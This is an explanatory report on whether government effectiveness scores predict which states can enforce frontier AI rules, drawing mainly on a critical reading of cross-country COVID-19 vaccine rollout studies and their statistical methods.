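# Does Government Effectiveness Predict Which States Can Enforce Frontier AI Rules? The Evidence from Vaccine Rollout

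## What are state capacity, government effectiveness and frontier AI rules?

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why two governments can adopt the same policy and get very different results. State capacity can't be observed directly, so researchers usually use a score as a proxy, commonly the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness. One cross-country study found that, among countries that had COVID-19 vaccines, those with higher scores gave them faster in the first months of vaccination. Several governments have since begun writing frontier AI rules, which apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Can the same score help predict which states will be able to enforce them?

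### State capacity and its two sides

A state's internal capacity is its ability to carry out policy at home, such as issuing passports within the promised three weeks. Its external capacity is its ability to influence outcomes outside its territory, such as whether other countries let its passport holders in without a visa.

External capacity can come from economic power, as when a government offers trade or investment in return for what it wants. It can also come from soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to get what one wants from others through attraction and cooperation instead of force or payment. A state can be strong on one side of state capacity and weak on the other. For example, a small, well-run state may issue passports on time but have little say in where they are accepted.

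Government effectiveness is a World Bank score for the perceived quality of a country's public services, its civil service and the way it carries out policy. The Bank builds it from surveys and expert ratings, not from counts of permits issued or inspections made.

The score is a proxy for internal capacity only. This matters for AI because most states that want to regulate the strongest models do not host the companies that make them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty such places, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues write that each has to govern models made abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax". That is too strong for a market as large as the EU's, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a big market gives a government some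 leverage. But foreign companies could still ignore an excellent regulator in Nairobi or Santiago.

### Three rules for frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many tasks. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nearly all the others are American or Chinese. Schwab and colleagues counted only companies whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which excluded even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk" and so falls under the Act's heaviest duties.

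Frontier AI rules are legal duties on developers of frontier AI. The relevant ones here are compute reporting, audits and licensing, which require quite different things.

Under compute reporting, a developer must tell the state about training runs or computing clusters above a set size. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.) *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is a promising thing to ask about. A large run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity, and officials can measure and verify the amount of computing. The paper also discusses reports from cloud companies, which officials could compare with the developers' figures. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order created a reporting duty for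 systems larger than any that then existed (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The federal government revoked the order a little over a year later, in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A state with such a rule has to receive the reports, protect the commercial secrets in them, check the figures and know what it will do when a reported figure is large.

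In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer or its model against a stated requirement. The developer must give the auditor access to its records or model. The state must decide what the auditor checks and who counts as qualified and independent, and it must act on bad reports. Legislators have found audit requirements hard to keep in bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drafts of California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the final texts dropped the requirement. Those laws only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its S.B. 315. The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluation, but its voluntary code of practice does, with exceptions for models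 similar to one already judged safe and for developers that cannot find suitable experts.

Licensing means that a company may not train or release a model without the state's permission. It relies most on officials, because companies cannot lawfully proceed until they decide. Officials need a standard for judging applications, people able to apply it, and a way to stop companies that proceed without permission. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, as CSIS recalls, but political support has since declined. The US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary early government access to new models.

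CSIS found that all nine frameworks share only four duties: writing a safety plan, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing them. Compute reporting, audits and licensing are not among them. Some of the available evidence on enforcement will therefore concern milder duties than the ones in question. If a state can check that a company has posted its safety plan online, that does not show it can check a training run.

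### From an adopted rule to a working one

Implementation is everything a state does to make an adopted rule work. The state designates an authority to supervise the rule, staffs that authority, uses its powers and obtains compliance. Enforcement is the part of implementation in which the authority detects violations and compels companies to comply.

Much of what is called AI regulation has not been adopted in binding form. Schwab and colleagues reviewed 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. They studied twenty jurisdictions, deliberately excluding the United States and China, and only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide rules in force requiring developers to assess the systemic risks of their models. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and a much wider range of AI policy.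 Its results, reported in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, show that 78 percent of the frameworks in Global South countries are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

It is also doubtful that adopting AI rules reflects administrative strength at all. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* reports that AI journalism was most enthusiastic when regulatory activity rose most sharply. Its statistical tests could not determine whether media attention drove the laws or the two rose together. If attention does drive the laws, the number of AI laws reflects news coverage rather than administrative strength.

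Designation is a government's formal naming of the authority that will supervise compliance with a rule, and it can lag behind the law. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, a list of national contact points, puts an asterisk beside each country whose decision still awaits final adoption. These national authorities supervise AI products and uses, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so a late designation in one member state does not by itself leave frontier developers unsupervised.

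The authority also needs skilled staff. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, predicted in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* that authorities would need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. He said the Commission faced the same competition for talent as the member states. He also doubted that governments with strained budgets would put AI supervision ahead of public services, and thought that even well-funded ones might hesitate to police an industry they were paying to grow. A score for administrative quality may not capture that unwillingness. Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators have limited expertise in frontier AI and limited access to information about it. They recommended broad principles over detailed rules at first, though they acknowledged that principles take more resources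 to enforce, and they urged governments to build regulatory capacity quickly.

Staff may still have few legal powers to use. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacked the legal power to act on its findings. Prabhakar and colleagues describe Japan's AI Promotion Act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. The Act could still work through persuasion, since companies may care about their standing with the Japanese government, but a researcher who counted fines would miss that success.

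The last step depends partly on the companies. *AI regulation*, a law article that treats regulation as a game between governments and firms, describes several possible outcomes besides compliance, including successful evasion and a company's departure from the country. An essay in ProMarket describes a middle case in which only some companies comply. This can happen when a government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially if enforcement requires cooperation across borders. The essay's example of departure is Google and Meta leaving China.

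A state can pass an AI law and appoint a regulator yet still be unable to enforce the law. Suppose a country requires every company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to report the run within thirty days. It names its telecommunications regulator as the authority on time, and the finance ministry approves twelve posts. The regulator fills only four, with good telecoms lawyers, because people who have run large training clusters can earn several times the salary elsewhere. Two developers send in reports. A third, whose servers are abroad, writes that its latest run was just under the threshold. The regulator has the power to demand the company's computing records but never does, because nobody on its staff could interpret them.

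A country with frontier AI statutes and designated authorities would get full marks from a researcher who counted them, even if the state did not know about the largest training runs. A researcher who checked for that knowledge would fail it. The same country may have an excellent tax office and hospitals, and a high government effectiveness score.

Governments do not always take the steps in order. According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. No federal statute on frontier AI backs these agreements. A government can therefore get some of what an audit rule would provide without adopting one, at least while the companies are willing to take part.

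### No direct study found

The direct way to answer the question would be to measure how well many countries with frontier AI rules enforce them, then test whether those with higher government effectiveness do better after allowing for income and other differences. Searches of preprints and the open web up to early December 2026 found no such study, though they may have missed one. Several recent works come close enough to show what is missing.

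*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, comes nearest. It rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness. About two thirds of the countries had what the report calls relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and for dedicated regulators. A little over 40 percent had them for independent verification and compliance review, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents. High-income countries did better overall. Richer countries also tend to have higher government effectiveness scores, so this could be because effectiveness matters or because money alone does, though the report notes that income does not fully explain the differences. The ratings come from public information about each country's preparations, so a good mark for verification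 shows that a country has arrangements to verify, but not whether anyone has used them on a frontier developer.

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) comes close to stating the hypothesis when it says that many middle-income countries show policy intent "but struggle with enforcement and coordination". The article discusses the AGILE Index, which a group of Chinese research institutions built from 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators. Such an index is better evidence of which rules and institutions a state has set up than of whether companies follow the rules.

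Two of the works already mentioned cannot test whether government effectiveness predicts enforcement of frontier AI rules. Schwab and colleagues recorded each authority's powers, but not whether it has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them. Prabhakar and colleagues scored eight jurisdictions on their written policies and state that they do not estimate enforcement success. Zakharkina (2025), in *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, covers enough countries for a proper test, 97 over four years, but studies the reverse relationship, whether readiness for AI makes governments better. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governing frontier AI requires stronger policy capacity, but does not test this empirically.

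The evidence gap is unlikely to close soon. The vaccine study could compare more than a hundred countries that were doing roughly the same thing in the same months, using daily counts of doses. Frontier AI rules bind only a few companies in a few places. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and there is no measure of enforcement comparable to the dose count. A regression on so few cases could not separate the effect of government effectiveness from the effects of wealth, market size or having the developers based in the country.

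So the answer has to come from indirect evidence: how well the vaccine finding holds up, whether the same score predicts enforcement of older kinds of regulation, and what governments have managed so far under existing AI rules. Each piece bears on a particular step of implementation, and some steps are easier to observe than others. Governments publish the date they designate an authority, but a developer's compliance with a reporting duty may be visible only to the developer and the regulator. In the invented country above, even the regulator couldn't see it.

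## What did the vaccine study find?

In early 2021, nearly every government wanted COVID-19 vaccines, but most could not get them. Only 54 countries had begun vaccinating by the end of January. By the end of March, 160 of the 204 countries with data had begun, but 91 countries had given fewer than 10 doses per 100 people, while 13 had given more than 50. *The impact of state capacity on the cross-country variations in COVID-19 vaccination* (Tevdovski, Jolakoski and Stojkoski, 2022) tested whether state capacity could explain these differences.

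The vaccine study found that countries with more soft power were more likely to have started vaccinating by 31 March 2021. Among the countries that had started, those with higher government effectiveness had given more doses per person. This second result, about speed, is the one that might carry over to AI rules. The results fall well short of showing that effectiveness mattered more than economic or soft power.

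### Separating starting from speed

Tevdovski and colleagues split vaccination into two tasks. A government first had to obtain vaccines while demand far exceeded supply, which they treat as a matter of external capacity. It then had to organise the injections, which they treat as a matter of internal capacity, measured by government effectiveness.

The study measured soft power using "soft presence", part of an index from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Soft presence combines indicators such as development aid, tourism, migration, patents, scientific articles and sporting results. These show how visible a country is abroad, which is only indirect evidence of whether drug companies and other governments will do what it wants.

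Rollout speed is hard to study because the countries that had started vaccinating were not a random sample. Whatever helped them start may also have helped them go fast. This could bias a regression on those countries, meaning an equation that estimates how doses differ between countries that have different effectiveness scores but are otherwise alike on the recorded variables.

The textbook parallel is women's wages, the example used in *heckman*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata. Researchers only see wages for women who work. Women who could earn little are less likely to take a job, so the average observed wage is higher than the average wage all women could expect.

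The economist James Heckman's selection model deals with this in two steps. The first is a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which here estimates each country's probability of having started:

Pr(Vᵢ = 1) = Φ(β₁X₁ᵢ + γZ₁ᵢ)

Vᵢ is 1 if country i had started vaccinating and 0 otherwise. X₁ᵢ stands for political and economic variables such as soft presence, and Z₁ᵢ for pandemic variables such as the number of recorded cases. The regression estimates the weights β₁ and γ. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent and 1.28 becomes about 90 percent.

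The second step uses only the countries that had started. In its standard form it is:

ln(vᵢ) = β₂X₂ᵢ + δZ₂ᵢ + ρσλᵢ + error

Here vᵢ is the number of doses per 100 people, and X₂ᵢ includes government effectiveness. The new term, ρσλᵢ, corrects for how countries got into the sample. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) explain in *Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of how criminologists use the model, that the correction treats selection as a missing-variable problem. The missing variable is λᵢ, the inverse Mills ratio, which researchers calculate from the first step.

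λᵢ is large for a country that started against the odds and small for one that was almost sure to start. It is about 0.80 for a country with a 50 percent chance and 0.11 for one with a 95 percent chance. A country that started against the odds probably had some advantage missing from the data, perhaps an unusually energetic health minister. If such advantages also raised the number of doses, then ρ, the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two steps, is positive. σ is the typical size of the unexplained part of the second step.

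According to the Stata manual, the model used for this correction depends on being correctly specified much more than an ordinary regression does. A simpler alternative is the two-part model, a probit followed by a separate regression without the λᵢ term. The manual describes it as especially attractive when the problem is taking the logarithm of zero, as it is for countries that had given no doses. Tevdovski and colleagues do not report results from a two-part model, or an estimate of ρ that would show how much the correction mattered.

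### Effectiveness and the number of doses

The table below gives the study's coefficients for soft presence in the first step and government effectiveness in the second. Standard errors, in brackets, measure how much an estimate could vary by chance. A coefficient at least twice its standard error is usually statistically significant.

| Version of the model | Countries | Soft presence (log), for starting | Government effectiveness, for log doses |
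|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 129 | 0.584 (0.186) | 0.526 (0.129) |
| Adding health and military spending and the government's pandemic response | 121 | 0.587 (0.190) | 0.831 (0.240) |
| Also adding GDP per capita, exports and share of people over 65 | 118 | 0.685 (0.259) | 0.828 (0.262) |
| Check: without China and Russia | 117 | 0.595 (0.199) | 0.780 (0.248) |
| Check: EU as one country | 97 | 0.780 (0.192) | 0.707 (0.160) |
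| Check: lower bound of effectiveness score | 120 | 0.586 (0.205) | 0.024 (0.008) |
| Check: upper bound of effectiveness score | 120 | 0.612 (0.208) | 0.027 (0.009) |
| Check: first step asks about 20 percent coverage | 128 | 0.383 (0.158) | 0.442 (0.164) |

The second step predicts the logarithm of doses per person, so its coefficients translate into ratios. Suppose two countries have the same income, days since first vaccination and other controls, but one scores a full point higher on government effectiveness. The coefficient in the fullest model is 0.828. If the logs are natural logs, the model predicts that the higher-scoring country gave e^0.828, or about 2.3, times as many doses per person. If the lower-scoring country gave 10 doses per 100 people, the higher-scoring one would have given about 23.

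The coefficient is 0.828 with a standard error of 0.262, so the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4, a modest advantage, to about 3.8, a very large one. These ratios are for a full-point difference, which is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation among the countries that had started. A half-point difference gives a ratio of about 1.5.

Government effectiveness stayed significant in all five robustness checks. Tevdovski and colleagues removed China and Russia because both relied on vaccines from their own state-backed producers. They treated the EU as one country, using population-weighted averages, because the European Commission had led vaccine purchasing for all its members.

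Two further checks used the lower and upper bounds of the effectiveness score to allow for its margin of error. The bounds appear to be on a scale of 0 to 100, which would explain why the coefficients are so small. If so, a 25-point difference would be associated with roughly 1.8 to 2 times as many doses, in line with the other results.

The last check produced the weakest result. Its first step dealt with whether a country had given at least one dose to more than 20 percent of its people by the end of April, and its second step covered only the countries that had. The coefficient on effectiveness fell to 0.442, a ratio of about 1.6 per point. Some weakening is expected, because comparing only the leaders leaves out most of the slow countries. The weaker result also means that the factor of 2.3 should not be applied to countries that are already doing well.

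More seriously, the study has no variable for how many doses each country had received. Suppose two countries of equal size start on the same day and use every dose as soon as it arrives. If one receives a million doses and the other 200,000, the first will have given five times as many, though both are equally good at vaccinating. If countries with high effectiveness scores also tended to receive more doses, some of the effect of that larger supply would appear in the regression as an effect of government effectiveness.

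The study adjusts for late starts. Each additional day since a country's first vaccination was associated with about 4 percent more doses. This adjustment helps with countries supplied by COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, whose first delivery reached Ghana only on 24 February 2021. But it doesn't account for small deliveries, so the published result may partly reflect success in getting supplies. Doses given as a share of doses received would have been a better measure of internal capacity.

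### Effectiveness and income

Well-run countries tend to be rich, and rich countries could buy more vaccine, so government effectiveness might just be a proxy for income. To address this, Tevdovski and colleagues added GDP per capita to their fullest model. In the speed equation, the coefficient on GDP per capita was −0.124, with a standard error of 0.347, while the coefficient on effectiveness was 0.828 and remained significant. Taken at face value, rollout speed depended on government effectiveness but not on income.

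The estimate for income is too imprecise to support the second half of that claim. If two countries have the same effectiveness score and one is four times as rich, the coefficient implies that the richer one gave about 16 percent fewer doses per person. But the 95 percent interval runs from a third as many doses as the poorer country to more than twice as many, so the data fit a large advantage for rich countries about as well as a large disadvantage.

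Part of the reason is collinearity, meaning that some of the explanatory variables move together so closely that their effects are hard to separate in a regression. If every rich country had an effective government and every poor country an ineffective one, it would be statistically impossible to tell whether wealth or government effectiveness sped up vaccination. Real data contain exceptions, such as poor countries that run their public services well, but the estimates depend heavily on them, and the standard errors are larger when there are fewer of them.

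When a regression has two explanatory variables with correlation r, collinearity multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 1/√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error by only about 15 percent, but a correlation of 0.8 raises it by two thirds, and a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles it.

The variables added in the study's later models seem to overlap heavily with government effectiveness. In the basic model, the standard error on effectiveness was 0.129. Adding health spending, military spending and the government's pandemic response raised it to 0.240, and adding GDP per capita, exports and the share of older people raised it to 0.262. The sample shrank only from 129 countries to 118, too little to explain the doubling. Very roughly, the increase implies that the added variables could predict three quarters of the variation in effectiveness that the basic model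 used. GDP per capita added little to the standard error, probably because the model already included health spending per person, which contains much of the same information.

Collinearity inflates the standard error but does not in itself bias the estimate. The coefficient of 0.828 is still more than three times its standard error, which is evidence that effectiveness predicts speed among countries with similar incomes. But only this model includes GDP per capita. All five robustness checks omit it, though they keep health spending, a partial substitute. The study therefore doesn't test whether the link between effectiveness and speed at a given income, the result that matters most here, would hold if the sample or definitions changed.

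### Soft power and starting

Countries that had started vaccinating had an average soft presence score of about 80, compared with under 5 for those that had not, though a few countries with very high scores raised the first group's average.

In the basic probit model, soft presence has a coefficient of 0.584, which means that doubling a country's soft presence adds about 0.40 to the probit index. That would raise a 50 percent chance of having started vaccinating to about 66 percent, and a 90 percent chance to about 95 percent. Soft presence was statistically significant in every version of the model.

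The coefficient on GDP per capita was again statistically insignificant, at −0.190 with a standard error of 0.797. Tevdovski and colleagues concluded that soft power mattered more than economic power for securing vaccines. They attribute this to governments using their diplomats to compete for supplies.

That is plausible, but the evidence against economic power is thin. In the same model, health spending per person strongly predicted starting, with a coefficient of 1.940 and a standard error of 0.587. Tevdovski and colleagues advise caution about the GDP result because health spending and GDP per capita are highly correlated. Before GDP and exports were added to the model, the coefficient on health spending was only 0.286 and insignificant. Such a jump after adding closely related variables is typical of collinearity, and suggests that the model could not separate their effects. When the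 EU was counted as one country, exports per person did predict starting, with a coefficient of 0.760 and a standard error of 0.339. Soft presence also depends partly on money, since foreign aid and patents are expensive.

The first step also includes very few countries that had not started vaccinating, which is another weakness. According to the study, 44 of the 204 countries with data had given no vaccines by the end of March. But the abstract gives a sample of 128 countries, and the appendix lists 117 that had started, which leaves only about 11 that had not. Most of the 44 must have dropped out of the sample, presumably because they lacked data on soft presence or another variable. The exact number probably varies between models, since the number of countries does.

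Eleven cases are few for learning what held countries back. In a regression with a yes-or-no outcome, the size of the smaller group limits what the data can show, however large the other group is. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 465 scenarios to see how the logit, a close relative of the probit, performs when the smaller group has few cases for each explanatory variable. They found that it overstated the associations. With six to ten cases per variable, the estimates were on average about 8 percent too large, and 31 percent too large in the worst scenario. Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, also describe a substantial bias away from zero.

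The fullest vaccine model has seven explanatory variables in its first step and only 11 non-starters, or about 1.6 cases per variable. That is far below the six to ten just mentioned. There is no agreed minimum, and van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the popular rule of ten is weak. But one of the more lenient earlier studies they discuss found severe problems at two to four cases per variable.

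Small samples also bring a risk of separation, which occurs when some combination of variables divides the two groups perfectly and the method cannot produce a usable estimate. That does not seem to have happened here, since the two groups' soft presence scores overlap somewhat and the standard errors are finite, but a few countries could still account for the result. The basic model is safer because its first step uses only soft presence and the number of cases. Its coefficient for soft presence is almost the same as the second model's.

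Soft presence also predicted which countries reached 20 percent coverage, though its coefficient fell to 0.383. Far more countries fell short of that mark than had failed to start vaccinating, so both groups in this check should have been reasonably large. The direction of the soft power result therefore looks believable, but its size and its supposed lead over economic power are much less certain.

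### Why effectiveness and soft power cannot be ranked

Tevdovski and colleagues included soft presence only in the equation for starting and government effectiveness only in the equation for speed. They describe effectiveness as replacing soft presence in the second step, so the study never tested the two variables against each other. It also does not show that soft power had no effect on speed, because they assumed this when they left soft presence out of the speed equation.

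Stata recommends including at least one variable in the first step that is left out of the second. Otherwise, as Bushway and colleagues explain, λᵢ can be almost a linear combination of variables already in the speed equation, and this collinearity makes the estimates unstable. In the basic model, soft presence was the only variable available to leave out.

Statistics alone still cannot justify the choice of which variable to omit. Bushway and colleagues stress that researchers must give convincing theoretical reasons to believe that the omitted variable affects selection but not the outcome. Leaving out a variable that clearly affects the outcome does not solve the problem. They found that criminologists rarely met this standard. Of 25 articles in one leading journal that used the method, 21 omitted no such variable.

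The vaccine study leaves soft power out of its speed equation on the theory that external capacity brings vaccines into a country and internal capacity distributes them. But vaccines arrive in many shipments. A government with influence abroad could use it to obtain later deliveries as well as the first, and every delivery raised the number of doses it could give by 31 March. The 20 percent check is consistent with this, since soft presence predicted whether a country had reached substantial coverage, though part of that may reflect an earlier start. If soft power did affect later deliveries, the speed equation omits an important variable, and the coefficient on effectiveness could include some of its effect, to the extent that well-run countries also have more influence abroad.

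The study also did not test whether government effectiveness predicted which countries had started vaccinating after adjusting for wealth. Countries that had started scored 0.17 on average for effectiveness and those that had not scored −1.14, a gap of 1.31 points. Part of that gap surely reflects wealth, but a well-run health ministry might also have been quicker to sign contracts, approve vaccines and arrange cold storage.

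The coefficients from the two steps cannot be compared directly. In the fullest model, soft presence has a coefficient of 0.685 and effectiveness has one of 0.828, but the first relates to the probability of starting and the second to the logarithm of doses, and the two scores use different units. A fair comparison would need both variables in the same equation, on a common scale. The two-part model would have allowed this, because it has no correction term and so no variable has to be left out.

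The claim about economic power has slightly better support, because the speed equation included both effectiveness and GDP per capita, and only effectiveness was significant. But this doesn't show that effectiveness had a larger effect, especially since the interval for GDP per capita is so wide. It is more accurate to say that soft power predicted which countries had started vaccinating, and effectiveness predicted how many doses those countries had given, including in the one model that controlled for GDP per capita.

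### The earlier version of the study

The team posted the first version in March 2021, using data on 189 countries up to 30 January. In it, economic power and soft power were both robust predictors of starting vaccination. The published version still includes soft power in its headline findings, but no longer includes economic power.

The change could be real. Rich countries may have dominated vaccination in the first weeks, when only countries with large advance orders had any vaccine, and their advantage may have faded as supplies spread. By the end of March, most countries had received some vaccine, so those still waiting were no longer typical of poorer countries.

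The data also changed between versions, which affects what each could detect. If the earlier sample included all 54 countries that had begun vaccinating by the end of January, it also contained about 135 that had not. That makes it much better for studying which countries started than the published sample, which has only about 11 non-starters. The published sample is better for studying speed because it has 117 starters, more than twice as many. It therefore includes more countries whose effectiveness is unusually high or low for their income, which are needed to separate the effects of effectiveness and income.

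The published version is therefore the better guide to effectiveness and speed. The earlier version deserves at least as much weight on starting vaccination, and in that version economic power mattered as well as soft power.

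## Do other studies of the pandemic agree?

Most other studies that compared vaccination with governance scores also found that better-governed countries vaccinated faster. The studies agree less when they control for income, health care and political conditions, and in one study of 103 countries the link with government effectiveness disappeared. Trust predicted how many people caught the virus, but government effectiveness did not.

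### Governance and early vaccination

*Cross-country evidence on the role of national governance in boosting COVID-19 vaccination* (Aida and Shoji, 2022) compared 167 countries, leaving out 11 that produced vaccines. It used the World Bank's 2019 scores for six aspects of governance, including government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. The six scores move together so closely that a single composite index accounted for about 85 percent of their variation.

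Aida and Shoji adjusted for GDP per capita, population, COVID-19 cases before vaccines arrived, and membership of an international body that harmonises drug standards. Countries one standard deviation higher on the composite gave their first dose 9.1 days earlier (95 percent interval 2.4 to 15.8). By the end of July 2021, they had given 12.1 more doses per 100 people (95 percent interval 4.8 to 19.3). This is a sizeable advantage given that the average country had given 46, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation because countries varied so widely.

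When Aida and Shoji tested the six scores separately, effectiveness had the largest coefficient for both outcomes. They warn that the differences between the scores were small, so their results are weak evidence that effectiveness mattered more than, say, the rule of law.

The vaccine study left open whether government effectiveness also helped countries start vaccinating. In Aida and Shoji's data, effectiveness predicted an earlier first dose, even after adjusting for income.

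Tatar, Faraji and colleagues (2021), in *The role of good governance in the race for global vaccination*, used the same six scores to sort 172 countries into four groups, then counted how many had started vaccinating.

| Governance scores | Countries | Started by 20 January 2021 | Started by 31 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 77 | 11 | 58 |
| Fairly good | 41 | 23 | 38 |
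| Best | 24 | 17 | 24 |

The pattern is striking, but the best-governed group consists almost entirely of rich countries, and the comparison doesn't adjust for income. Tatar and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict from the six scores which countries had started by 20 January. It was right about 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for guessing that no country had started.

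Effectiveness ranked third among the six scores in that model and fourth in the March version. These rankings mean little because the scores overlap so much that the algorithm can use one in place of another.

Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea are informative exceptions, because they had very high governance scores but started late. New Zealand had almost eliminated the virus, so it had less reason to hurry. Tatar and colleagues attribute Japan's delay to a cautious approval process, and suggest that public doubts about vaccine safety may have slowed South Korea. Start dates alone therefore can't show whether a government was poorly organised or was capable but saw no urgency.

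Two smaller studies also support the link. Benati and Coccia (2022), in *Global analysis of timely COVID-19 vaccinations*, found a correlation of 0.58 between overall governance and doses per person across 112 countries in early 2021. Their partial correlation adjusted only for population density, and they acknowledge leaving out factors such as health spending. Omidvar Tehrani and Perkins (2022), in *Community Health Resources, Globalization, Trust in Science, and Voting*, found that perceived government effectiveness predicted vaccination rates in up to 95 countries, as did trust in science, voter turnout and the share of public money that local governments control.

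### Income, schooling and supply

The most awkward result for the hypothesis comes from Pattanshetty, Pardesi and Gudi (2022). *A Comparative Analysis on the Social Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage* examined the share of people who had received at least one vaccine dose by the end of July 2021. Taken alone, government effectiveness had a correlation of 0.77 with coverage, compared with 0.71 for GDP per capita.

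Pattanshetty and colleagues then put effectiveness into a regression with ten other variables, including GDP per capita, political stability, health spending and the number of doctors. Among 103 countries that the World Bank does not class as fragile or affected by conflict, the coefficient on effectiveness was practically zero (−0.03), while GDP per capita remained significant. Among the 19 fragile or conflict-affected countries, the coefficient was 1.39, but that estimate is very unreliable because the regression had 11 variables and so few countries.

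They nevertheless conclude that effectiveness was the strongest and most statistically significant factor. That fits the simple correlation but not their own full model.

The full model's estimate is too imprecise to show that effectiveness was irrelevant. Its standard error was roughly 0.25, so the 95 percent interval for a one-point difference in effectiveness runs from about 40 percent lower coverage to nearly 60 percent higher. That range includes a useful advantage, but not one as large as the vaccine study's central estimate of 2.3 times as many doses. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the outcomes and dates differ.

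Effectiveness may also work through some of the ten other variables. Suppose a competent health ministry trains more nurses, who speed up vaccination. A regression that compares countries with equal numbers of nurses will miss that part of the ministry's contribution.

Supply raises the same difficulty. Deb, Furceri and colleagues (2021), in *Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Rollouts and Their Effects on Health Outcomes*, examined vaccination up to 20 June 2021. They estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each of four factors added to vaccination rates:

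- COVID-19 cases per person in 2020: 10 percentage points
- health infrastructure: 6 points
- vaccine orders by January 2021: 4 points
- public willingness to be vaccinated: 2.3 points

Together the four factors explained almost 60 percent of the variation between countries. Countries that made vaccines had vaccinated about 41 percent of their people on average, compared with about 20 percent in other countries.

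Deb and colleagues' main regression has no variable for government effectiveness, so it cannot show that effectiveness was unimportant. It does include vaccine orders as a rough measure of supply, which Tevdovski and colleagues did not measure. But early orders could reflect money, good administration or urgency. The United States and the EU ordered vaccines before regulators had approved them, while several Asian governments that had the virus under control were slower to negotiate.

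Ngo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *How education and GDP drive the COVID-19 vaccination campaign*, also left out government effectiveness. They measured how many days 118 countries took from the start of their campaigns to reach successive levels between 1 and 30 doses per 100 people. Each extra year of expected schooling was associated with reaching 1 dose per 100 people 5.4 days sooner and 30 doses 3.9 days sooner. An extra $1,000 of GDP per capita had no clear association with the time taken to reach 1 dose, but was associated with reaching 30 doses about a day sooner.

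The income result is more robust than the schooling result. Ngo and colleagues weighted countries by population. When they weighted every country equally instead, schooling was no longer significant at the 20- and 30-dose marks, but GDP per capita still was. Schooling and income may also partly be proxies for government effectiveness.

Income became more important over time, which helps to explain why the studies disagree. Tevdovski and colleagues found no clear effect of GDP per capita at the end of March, whereas Pattanshetty and colleagues found a strong one at the end of July. Ngo and colleagues found the same shift within one set of countries. Perhaps even rich countries had few doses at first, and their larger orders made a difference only later.

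Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Aida and Shoji also used data from the end of July and still found that better-governed countries had an advantage over others with similar incomes. Their regression controlled for far fewer variables than Pattanshetty and colleagues' did. Most plausibly, governance and income both helped, but the estimated effect of governance depends heavily on which other variables the regression includes.

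### Does effectiveness matter less in rich countries?

Aida and Shoji repeated their analysis on the 133 countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Among the non-OECD countries, a one-standard-deviation improvement in governance was associated with a first dose 11.4 days earlier and 13.0 more doses per 100 people, compared with 9.1 days and 12.1 doses in the full sample. If governance matters less in rich countries, the vaccine evidence is weakest for many of the states now writing frontier AI rules.

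The difference of about two days and one dose is too small to support that conclusion, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The two samples also overlap, since four fifths of the countries in the full sample are outside the OECD. Aida and Shoji give no separate estimate for the 34 OECD members. They also excluded vaccine producers, which left out the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

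*COVID-19 vaccination and governance* (Lupu and Tiganasu, 2023) found the opposite pattern. It tracked the share of fully vaccinated people in 170 countries over the four quarters of 2021. The coefficient on government effectiveness rose with income, from 0.059 in low-income countries to 0.120 in middle-income countries and 0.198 in high-income countries.

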